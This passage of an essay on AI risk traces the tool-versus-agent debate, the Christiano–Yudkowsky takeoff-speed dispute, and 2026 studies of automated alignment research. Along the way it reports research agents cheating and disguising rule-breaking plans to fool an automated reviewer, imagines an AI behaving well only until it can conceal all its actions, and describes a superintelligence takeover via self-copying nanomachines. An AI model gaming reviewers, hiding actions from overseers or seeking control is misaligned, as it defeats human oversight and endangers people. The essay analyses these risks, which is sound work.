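The help could come from specialised programs. Karnofsky imagined a "philosopher AI" that did only philosophy, at a superhuman level, and quickly surpassed everything the institute had written. But his argument doesn't depend on a gradual takeoff. He pointed out that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight, without rewriting their own code. If someone discovered a good general method of prediction, a computer could overtake people at prediction just as quickly, and it would still only report its predictions.

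Karnofsky defended the fifth premise by comparing general intelligence with chess. A chess program can improve by trial and error because its programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. Nobody can simulate the whole world, so a program that designs better general AIs would need to understand what makes one AI more intelligent than another. He thought such a program would already be able to advise people on almost anything. If he was right, the standard scenario skips a stage in which the makers of a powerful agent could have consulted an advisory program before building it.

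Karnofsky didn't think advisory tools would make the world safe. Someone greedy could ask a tool how to build superweapons, and he told Tallinn that the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win. Friendliness theory wouldn't help, because such a person would ignore it.

Tallinn objected that Karnofsky was relying on too many conditions at once: the first general AI had to be a tool, it had to have no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to build an agent. Tallinn gave this combination a chance of less than 10 percent. Karnofsky answered that specialised tools would probably make the institute's work obsolete before any general AI existed. Tallinn also suggested that a trivial "master" program could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying it out. Karnofsky thought this was probably right but that sensible people wouldn't do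 it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

### Yudkowsky's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post. He thought Karnofsky was wrong about tools but conceded that the institute had not written clearly about them. Yudkowsky published a full reply later in 2012.

Yudkowsky argued that a plan can be dangerous even if the AI only displays it, because the program needs some rule for choosing what to show. In one reader's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will certainly die of it soon because it predicts that he will kill himself on reading this, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A less contrived problem is that people often can't check good advice. If a program recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer,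 nobody can tell by looking whether the resulting protein will do what the program predicts. Asking for plans that people can understand doesn't solve this, because the program may then choose plans for how convincing they sound.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a superhuman adviser would have much in common with a map program. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and harder problems need cleverer search methods. Researchers needed about thirty years and new algorithms to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. An adviser that could outdo them would need to conduct original research and write its own programs. Making it safe would take mostly the same skills as making an agent safe, so the institute's work would still be useful.

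Yudkowsky answered that the institute hadn't discussed tools because hardly anyone had proposed them as the solution. I. J. Good and AI's founders John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't, and other experts each favoured a different solution. He also denied that most software gives advice. A car's stability control doesn't ask the driver for permission, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the delay of consulting a person would outweigh the benefit.

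These points count against the third and fourth premises, that capable AI can stay a tool and that tools don't deceive, but they don't show that weaker AI will be no help with safety. On that question, Yudkowsky argued that programmers could build a chess computer that played better than they did because they knew what winning was, even if they didn't know the right moves. But he saw no obvious way to write a program that would reliably solve a deep philosophical problem if its programmers didn't already know the answer. If he was right, AI would help first with problems where people can measure success, and the help Karnofsky most wanted might come last.

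### Why people replace tools with agents

Even if tools are safer, their owners may prefer agents. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for reaching a goal uses all of the owner's resources, and the AI itself is one of the most useful. An AI that gives good advice might therefore recommend that its owner let it do the job.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to win. The first is economic. Suppose a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes

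1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. If a person supervising a trading program takes up half the time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. The person also takes up more of the remaining time as the AI improves. After a tenfold speed-up of the AI's part, the person's share rises from 50 to about 91 percent, so the reward for removing the person grows.

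Chess went through this change. In "advanced chess", where players may consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, the humans' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to try next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after it also played against itself. A robot that studied a record of random arm movements would probably never learn to grip anything, because the record would contain no successful grips. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

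The argument about learning is weaker than it looks as a case against advisory AI, because developers can let a program experiment freely in training and then use the finished product only for advice. AlphaGo, for example, made its choices on a simulated board. The economic argument is harder to answer, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's order of tools before agents. In chess, people with computers played better for a time than either could alone. Gwern argues that such periods end and that competition shortens them, though he allows that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Karnofsky's safeguard depends on such a period lasting long enough for people to learn what they need.

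### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute known for his work on nanotechnology, revived the idea that useful systems would come before a general agent. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing its goals. He preferred to start from how developers produce AI systems and the tasks, or services, those systems perform.

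Drexler extends this argument to an intelligence explosion in his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI systems come from research and development, which is "a bunch of tasks to automate". One service might propose designs, for example, while others train and test them. As companies automate more of these tasks, AI improves the technology that produces AI. Eventually there are services for nearly everything people want done, including the development of new services. Drexler considers this whole collection to be general intelligence. Rohin Shah's summary of the report (2019) notes that AI could surpass human abilities through such an explosion before any single general agent existed.

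Drexler's model allows for agents too. The encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive AI services* quotes his description of them as "a class of service-providing products" that progress in AI doesn't depend on. Gwern reads him as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. That argument is weak for customers who want an AI to make as much money as possible by any means it can find, because they have little use for separate services.

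Karnofsky had doubted that self-improving software would lead to an intelligence explosion. Drexler showed that it could, even without an independent agent. This makes it more believable that advisory tools will come before independent agents, but it also makes that order a weaker safeguard. If automated research improves AI very quickly, people may have excellent advisers for only a few months before someone builds a powerful agent.

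### Advice came first, but not for long

The first general AI that millions of people used was advisory. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, answered questions and wrote drafts, and a person decided what to do with the results. To that extent, Karnofsky had the order right. But he and Drexler both expected specialised programs to do much of the work, whereas a single language model turned out to be useful for many different jobs. In 2023, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

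Agents followed quickly, much as Tallinn had suggested. People tried connecting OpenAI's language model to a command line as early as 2020, within weeks of getting access. A simple program can turn a model into an agent by carrying out the actions it proposes and feeding its answers back to it. Once models became reliable enough, companies trained them for this kind of work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that companies build agents because customers want them. By 2026 agents could carry out research for two days at a time. Useful advisers had preceded useful agents by only a few years, and most companies found the step more tempting than Karnofsky had expected.

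The premise that advisers have no reason to deceive has held up worse. Chat systems that can't act on anything still agree with users' mistaken beliefs, and under pressure they sometimes assert things that they contradict in other conversations. Training that rewards answers people like can produce this behavior without any secret plan. Users therefore have to check an adviser's advice, which is difficult in the cases where they most need help.

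### AI as a safety researcher

Karnofsky's safeguard now depends on whether AI can help people understand and control the agents they are already building. Paul Christiano later made a similar argument, that AI will speed up safety research before it becomes lethal. Two 2026 studies tested parts of this idea.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a common task in alignment, the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend. Each team of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one kind of bad behavior in a small language model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the result. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

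For each of three to five tests, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress: closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of another counts as 40 percent, not 50. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

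| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
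| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not been told about and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to their results.

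The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also admit that their check for damage could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model and hoping for a better score by chance, but none of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts.

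A smaller experiment came closer to what Karnofsky had in mind, with one AI helping to make a slightly more capable one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. The best result scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of all ten failures, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

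In all of this work, people had already named the failures and built the tests. Deciding what to study is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI could tell which of two proposals for safety research was better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that a human expert would agree with the researchers' choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 percent, or about 55 pairs. Random guessing would do at least as well roughly one time in 25.

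*TASTE* measures the quality of a proposal only by what experts prefer, so a low score doesn't prove that a model's judgement is poor. One commenter on the paper doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But if the experts are unreliable too, they can't use their own judgement to train a better adviser, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised in 2012.

People also need to know whether an AI that does research is honest about its work. In eight of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, an agent tried to get an automated reviewer to approve a rule-breaking plan by disguising it. None of the eight produced one of the three best methods for its problem, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An AI more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or report only its luckiest runs.

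Honest agents could mislead people as well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a company that combines many automated studies into one estimate of whether its next AI is safe. The studies may share errors because the agents have the same training and use similar methods. Suppose five studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If their errors all come from the same mistaken assumption, all five will miss it one time in five, and a company that treats the studies as independent will be far too confident. Reading the work more carefully may not prevent this. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who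 looked through them often got the wrong impression.

AI can therefore already help with safety problems that people can define and score, but it is much less dependable at deciding which problems matter or whether a system is safe overall. Karnofsky hoped for help mainly with the second kind of work. Research to make AI more capable is easier to score, and *TasteVal* (P-Zero Research, 2026) found that AI is already good at it. On eight open-ended tasks in AI development, the best model matched the top human experts while using less than half as much computing power for its experiments, although the estimate is imprecise. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could improve more slowly than the systems it is supposed to make safe. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short, whereas the failures of more advanced agents may appear only after days of work.

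## Would a slightly worse AI come first? Christiano against Yudkowsky, 2018 to 2021

Paul Christiano's argument for gradualism applies to both advisers and agents. Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse AI would arrive somewhat earlier and do almost as well at anything an overwhelming AI could do. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. Both men are blunt in the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), partly because neither could work out what the other's theory predicted.

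### The argument and its test

Christiano started from two claims. The first was that a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a good one, so when many people are trying, somebody finishes the worse one first. The second was that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would bring nearly as much economic growth and military power. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

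Competition for profit connects the two claims. Suppose a company can raise a billion dollars to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, someone could have raised half a billion to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If investors can see the opportunity, one of them will take it. The AI capable of taking over would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already made strange, and where most people were already alarmed.

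Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, translates into annual growth rates. If output grows at a steady annual rate *g* and doubles in *n* years, then (1 + *g*)^*n* = 2, so

*g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Time to double | Annual growth |
| --- | --- |
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
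| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The research group AI Impacts quotes a longer version of the test, in which an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year doubling.

A "slow" takeoff is therefore extremely fast by any past standard. During the debate, Christiano looked up recent world growth and found 3 to 4 percent a year since 2010, and 5.5 percent in 2006–2007. Even China averaged about 10 percent a year during its decades of rapid growth.

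Passing the test also doesn't guarantee much warning. Suppose growth has been normal and output then rises by 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent in successive years before doubling in the fifth. Output has more than doubled over the first four years, growing 135 percent, so the takeoff counts as slow. If output instead rises by 3, 3, 10 and 40 percent before the year in which it doubles, it has grown only 63 percent over those four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. People in the slow takeoff get three plainly abnormal years before the one-year doubling, only one more than people in the fast takeoff.

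Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. For any given date of superintelligence, gradual progress means that more happens beforehand. But people who expect gradual progress usually expect superintelligence later, so they also expect AI's largest effects later.

Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance that the world would fail his test, and perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky described.

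### Arguments for a jump

Yudkowsky generally complained that Christiano too easily inferred what a technology does from the ideas it contains. He argued that an earlier AI might use 19 of the 20 ideas that a later one needs and still have far less than 95 percent of its ability, or of its effect on the world. He knew of no company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency that launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

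Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shared ideas and was making a claim about abilities. If the final prototype could go from modest to overwhelming abilities in a day, then years earlier some system could have done it in a month, and that system would have taken off first. This reply accounts for inventions that suddenly worked once someone combined familiar parts, but only if AI's abilities rise smoothly, an assumption that conflicts with several arguments for a fast takeoff.

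One such argument is that general intelligence may depend on an insight that nobody has had yet. Christiano answered that AI had not depended much on single insights so far, and he saw no reason for general AI to be different. Yudkowsky cited fission weapons, the Wright brothers' airplane, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicted the shapes of proteins much better than specialists had expected. Christiano thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead by only a few years, because a large laboratory had taken over a problem from individual programmers. He expected that by the time general AI was close, companies would have spent trillions of dollars on the relevant technology and found the easy improvements.

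Yudkowsky's best reply was that the money might go to the wrong approaches. The Wright brothers spent a tiny amount compared with what the world spent on developing vehicles, but none of the other spending produced an airplane. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something important that people could discover but few have. Christiano's view seemed to require that no such secret remained about how to build general AI, and that several rich companies were already working on every profitable approach. Since 2021 the leading companies have converged on similar designs, which makes a neglected breakthrough less likely within language models. This convergence is much weaker evidence about other methods, such as the brain-like learning that Byrnes expects.

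A second argument concerns a threshold of generality, above which a system could learn to do anything if it had enough time. Christiano argued that the first AI to cross it will be slow, expensive and fairly weak, not like a person whose shrinking handicap has finally disappeared. AI designers want useful products, so if generality is useful, they will sacrifice speed or cheapness to get it early. Yudkowsky found this plausible, but thought it left open how long it would be before somebody gave the weak general AI a hundred times as much computing power. The first general AI might also be superhuman at things that come easily to software, whereas the first apes to think in general terms couldn't write code or do exact arithmetic.

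Language models have so far fitted Christiano's account better. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt almost any task described in words but did most of them badly. Making its successors reliable has taken years and far more than a hundred times the computing power. Yudkowsky, however, considered GPT-3's generality shallow and could reply that AI had not yet reached the threshold he had in mind.

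Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff came from the small biological step from chimpanzees to humans. He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for scientific ability, so a simple change that would have made them good at technology could go unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Companies that build AI, by contrast, are always looking for ways to make it more useful, so they should not overlook an easy improvement for long.

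Yudkowsky accepted that engineers would take a different path from evolution, but he saw no reason for that path to be smooth. A few added genes had given humans a great many abilities at once, so there must be at least one design in which a small addition has this effect, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI researchers might come across another. The human example is little help in judging whether they would do so before less general AI had transformed the economy.

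The remaining major argument is recursive self-improvement. Christiano answered that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy from nuclear physics, in which a mediocre reactor and a great one can be almost identical. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the one before. A burst of neutrons halves about every 700 generations if the factor is 0.999, but if it is 1.001, the burst doubles about every 700 generations until something stops it.

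The analogy suits a process that has to keep itself going, but people already keep AI research going, and Christiano was describing AI that adds to their work. Suppose people alone would improve AI by one unit a year, and AI's own contribution starts at 0.1 units and doubles every year. Total progress in successive years is then 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 units. AI's contribution overtakes people's in the fifth year, without a sudden jump in progress. Christiano asked why AI should overtake people only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds, and not when doubling took a year.

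Progress in Christiano's account can still end in an explosion. He suggested that if AI doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first takes twelve months and each takes half as long as the last, the total time approaches but never exceeds

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

Physical limits would cut the series short, but most of the acceleration would still come in the last few months. Christiano also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people who had been unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research one day began doing so, because they would be putting years of unused ability to work at once.

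Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

### How often technologies have jumped

Alexander calls this exchange of favourite examples "reference class tennis", which nobody wins because each side can always find another invention that was gradual or sudden. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to do better by searching the history of technology for jumps. They examined 38 trends, including ship size, the power of explosives and the time it took to cross the Atlantic.

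For each trend, the researchers calculated how many years it would have taken to reach the new level at the earlier rate of progress. If a vehicle speed record had been rising by one kilometer an hour each year and a new model beat it by 150 kilometers an hour, that would be a jump of 150 years. They found ten events that produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve a researcher fits to past progress. Suppose a record rose from 50 to 100 over the last decade and then leapt to 1,000. If progress had been linear, at 5 points a year, the leap equals 180 years of progress. If the record had been doubling every decade, the same leap equals 33 years and no longer counts as large.

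Grace's team chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so their count of ten events in 38 trends doesn't show that about a quarter of technologies jump. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by surveying technologies independently, and arrived at a rate of 24 percent, which is higher than one would expect from Christiano's argument. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 percent. AI is an old field whose easy discoveries may be gone, and it has no equivalent of the new physics behind nuclear weapons. A jump at about human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

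Many of the jumps were in features that impressed people but weren't worth much. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 40 kilometers into the air, about six times the previous record for a man-made object, but it achieved little militarily. This kind of jump hardly matters for Christiano's argument, because he expects smooth progress in what people are willing to pay for.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic fits Christiano's view less well. Airplanes had been improving steadily and were already much faster than ships, but they couldn't affect the record time for the crossing until one had the range to make it. The record then fell sharply. Similarly, an AI that can do nine-tenths of a job might be of little use until it can do the last tenth. Still, early airplanes were useful for shorter trips, and anyone watching their range increase could have seen the record coming.

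### Five percent growth until the end

Much of the 2021 debate was about whether AI would speed up economic growth before it became catastrophic, which is a separate question from whether its abilities would jump. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the world economy grows at about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Growth never reaches 19 percent a year before then, because governments and slow-moving institutions keep useful AI out of most of the economy.

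Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and then had to wait far longer for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. Perfect machine translation wouldn't remove the legal barriers to hiring people abroad. The company whose AI ended the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it. In his view, only an AI powerful enough to get around governments could change the economy's usual course, and such an AI would already be lethal.

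Christiano thought it improbable that every country would hold AI back in this way. He said AI could help people produce many more factories, robots, solar panels, power lines, mining equipment and computers. He also expected investment to rise from roughly $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021 to perhaps trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Events have since supported Christiano on investment, as a few large companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure by 2025. But the world economy was still growing at about 3 percent, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

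If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, AI can improve gradually without giving the public much warning. In Christiano's reassuring picture, AI gets better, businesses adopt it, growth rises, and people become alarmed and respond. But regulation can keep businesses from adopting AI. Yudkowsky also doubted that people would respond, because regulators kept to their usual pace during the Covid-19 pandemic even though everyone could see the danger.

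An AI's own choices could also hide the trend. Suppose its ability to conceal its actions rises smoothly. An AI that can conceal 95 percent of what it does has good reason to behave well, since its operators would probably catch it. That reason disappears once the AI is sure it can conceal everything, so its behavior could change completely between two versions with nearly the same abilities.

It is also hard to know what to plot. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal reports some improvement on a test in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians who later discover the right scale will draw a smooth curve through both years. The curve would be accurate, but it would not have helped people in the earlier year, who had only the journal article.

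Nine months before the debate, Kokotajlo (2020) made the most thorough case against using economic output as a measure, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both economic growth and the point of no return, but possibly through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who treats growth as a warning therefore has to show that the two are likely to coincide.

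Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave several reasons why the point of no return might come before AI speeds up the whole economy. Speeding up the economy means replacing workers on a huge scale, which requires AI to be cheaper than they are. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't do that, but it could be the power behind a political faction. New products also need testing and factories, whereas political and military campaigns can be quick. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI may not have to take over at all. It may only have to persuade officials that its safety measures worked and its critics are paranoid, and many respected people may already be making the same case.

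Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already fairly clear which part of the world would be in charge, though world output was still following its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. He admitted that the analogy is far from perfect, and the conquests took centuries, during which the losing side had plenty of signs other than growth figures that something was wrong.

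Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer or easier to understand. Small failures would offer lessons before a catastrophic one, and there would be many different kinds of AI rather than copies of a single model. Several projects would be near the front. People would be widely concerned about the risk, and the world would already be changing in strange and rapid ways. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but he thought it better to try to make a relevant definition precise than to adopt a precise but irrelevant one.

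Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and fast otherwise. Two invented cases show that a takeoff's speed by this test may not match how much warning people get. In the first, profitable AI and small accidents have alarmed everyone for years, but businesses adopt new technology so slowly that annual growth stays at 3 percent until after the point of no return. Growth then jumps to 300 percent without a period of growth near 30 percent, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, despite the years of warning. In the second, a government seizes the country's largest computing centers and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon outmaneuvers its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts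 as slow, although hardly anyone had time to react.

Output is also a weak measure for a purely arithmetical reason, which is that an enormous difference in AI's abilities can barely affect it. Suppose half of all spending goes on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and the other half on things it can't improve. The same basket of goods now costs 55 percent of what it did, so a given amount of work buys about 1.8 times as much as before. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same work still buys only about twice as much as before.

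After discussing the essay with Christiano, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano mainly argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each version and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. The fast spread of chatbots supports his view of deployment. But hundreds of millions of people have started using AI without any visible acceleration in world output, so growth figures have been a poor measure of how widely people use it. A four-year doubling of output would be strong evidence that the world was changing before superintelligence arrived, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that it wasn't.

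### What the two men could bet on

Christiano wanted to settle some of the disagreement with bets. Yudkowsky had written that people who accepted gradualist arguments were repeatedly "caught flatfooted" by systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano answered that nobody could claim such victories without saying beforehand what to expect. Yudkowsky's most confident predictions were about the end of the process, when it would be too late to collect on a bet. They agreed that a year of 10 percent growth in world output, clearly produced by AI, would favour Christiano's view, but they found no equivalent early sign for Yudkowsky's.

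They came close to a bet on Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually, which implies at most about $160 million a year in 2025. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Progress was much faster than Christiano guessed, but it came through a long series of coding assistants, each somewhat more useful than the last, as he had described.

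Christiano also predicted that shares in Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He thought Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost and expected competition to erode this markup as the market grew. But Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. One failed stock prediction doesn't refute a theory of takeoff, but this one bears directly on Christiano's assumption that no company can stay far ahead in an industry where everyone sees the profits and invests heavily.

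The bet they did record was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets school students six problems each year. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one of those years.

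Neither man expected an AI to win a gold medal, but Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would have risen by only about 10 percent, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent. Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to adjust much less, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

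AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) records OpenAI's report that an experimental model had done the same, solving the first five problems for 35 of the 42 points. There had been some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had asked for the stricter reading, which required the AI to exist before the contest. The market eventually settled in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

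Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Such a result would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on how much effort people put into a problem and less on slow, steady gains from larger models. But he warned that the bet would be poor evidence about the main dispute. Companies had invested little in proving theorems, so people could learn little from a surprise there about progress in crowded, profitable fields. Theorem proving also had hardly any earlier trend to break.

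The 2025 problems provided limited evidence even about AI's progress in mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that AI solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 contest, and another Google system had solved one rated 30 from an American competition in May 2025. Epoch AI concluded that the main advance was in reliability, since each system produced five proofs without a gap in a single attempt.

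Christiano's more confident prediction held. No AI solved the hardest problem in any of the four years, as determined by a rule he had written. Under that rule, the hardest problem in 2024 was not the one rated 40 that AlphaProof solved. He lost on the gold medal because progress was faster than he had expected, but slightly worse AI did come first. In 2024 AlphaProof and a second Google program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems, enough for silver.

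## An AI that builds nanotechnology: Christiano's objection of 2022

Nine months after his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any kind of intellectual work. Christiano replied two weeks later. Much of their disagreement concerns one thought experiment.

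In this scenario, a superintelligence gets access to the internet and works out, by thought alone, how to build self-copying machines as small as bacteria. It persuades or pays unwitting people to make the first ones. The machines multiply and spread unnoticed, and then everybody on Earth dies "within the same second".

Critics who know physics and chemistry doubt that thought can replace so many experiments. Christiano objects mainly to the order of events, because no earlier AI in the story has done anything important.

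### Thought in place of experiments

Yudkowsky had made the case for the power of thought in a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's talent. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, and each change carries one bit. After a month and a half, about four million bits have arrived. Scientists realise that the bits form a picture of a world with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and from the first few the scientists work out many of that world's laws.

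The people in the story turn out to be in the position of an AI. The senders are slow and rather stupid aliens, and humanity is probably a simulation on their computer. The humans pretend to be stupid too, read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, and trick one alien into making the humans' first tiny machines. From the start of two-way conversation, this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, so the humans live about 60 billion times as fast.

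Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Mathematically, one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits can therefore single out one of about a million equally likely possibilities, and a single picture can contain millions of bits.

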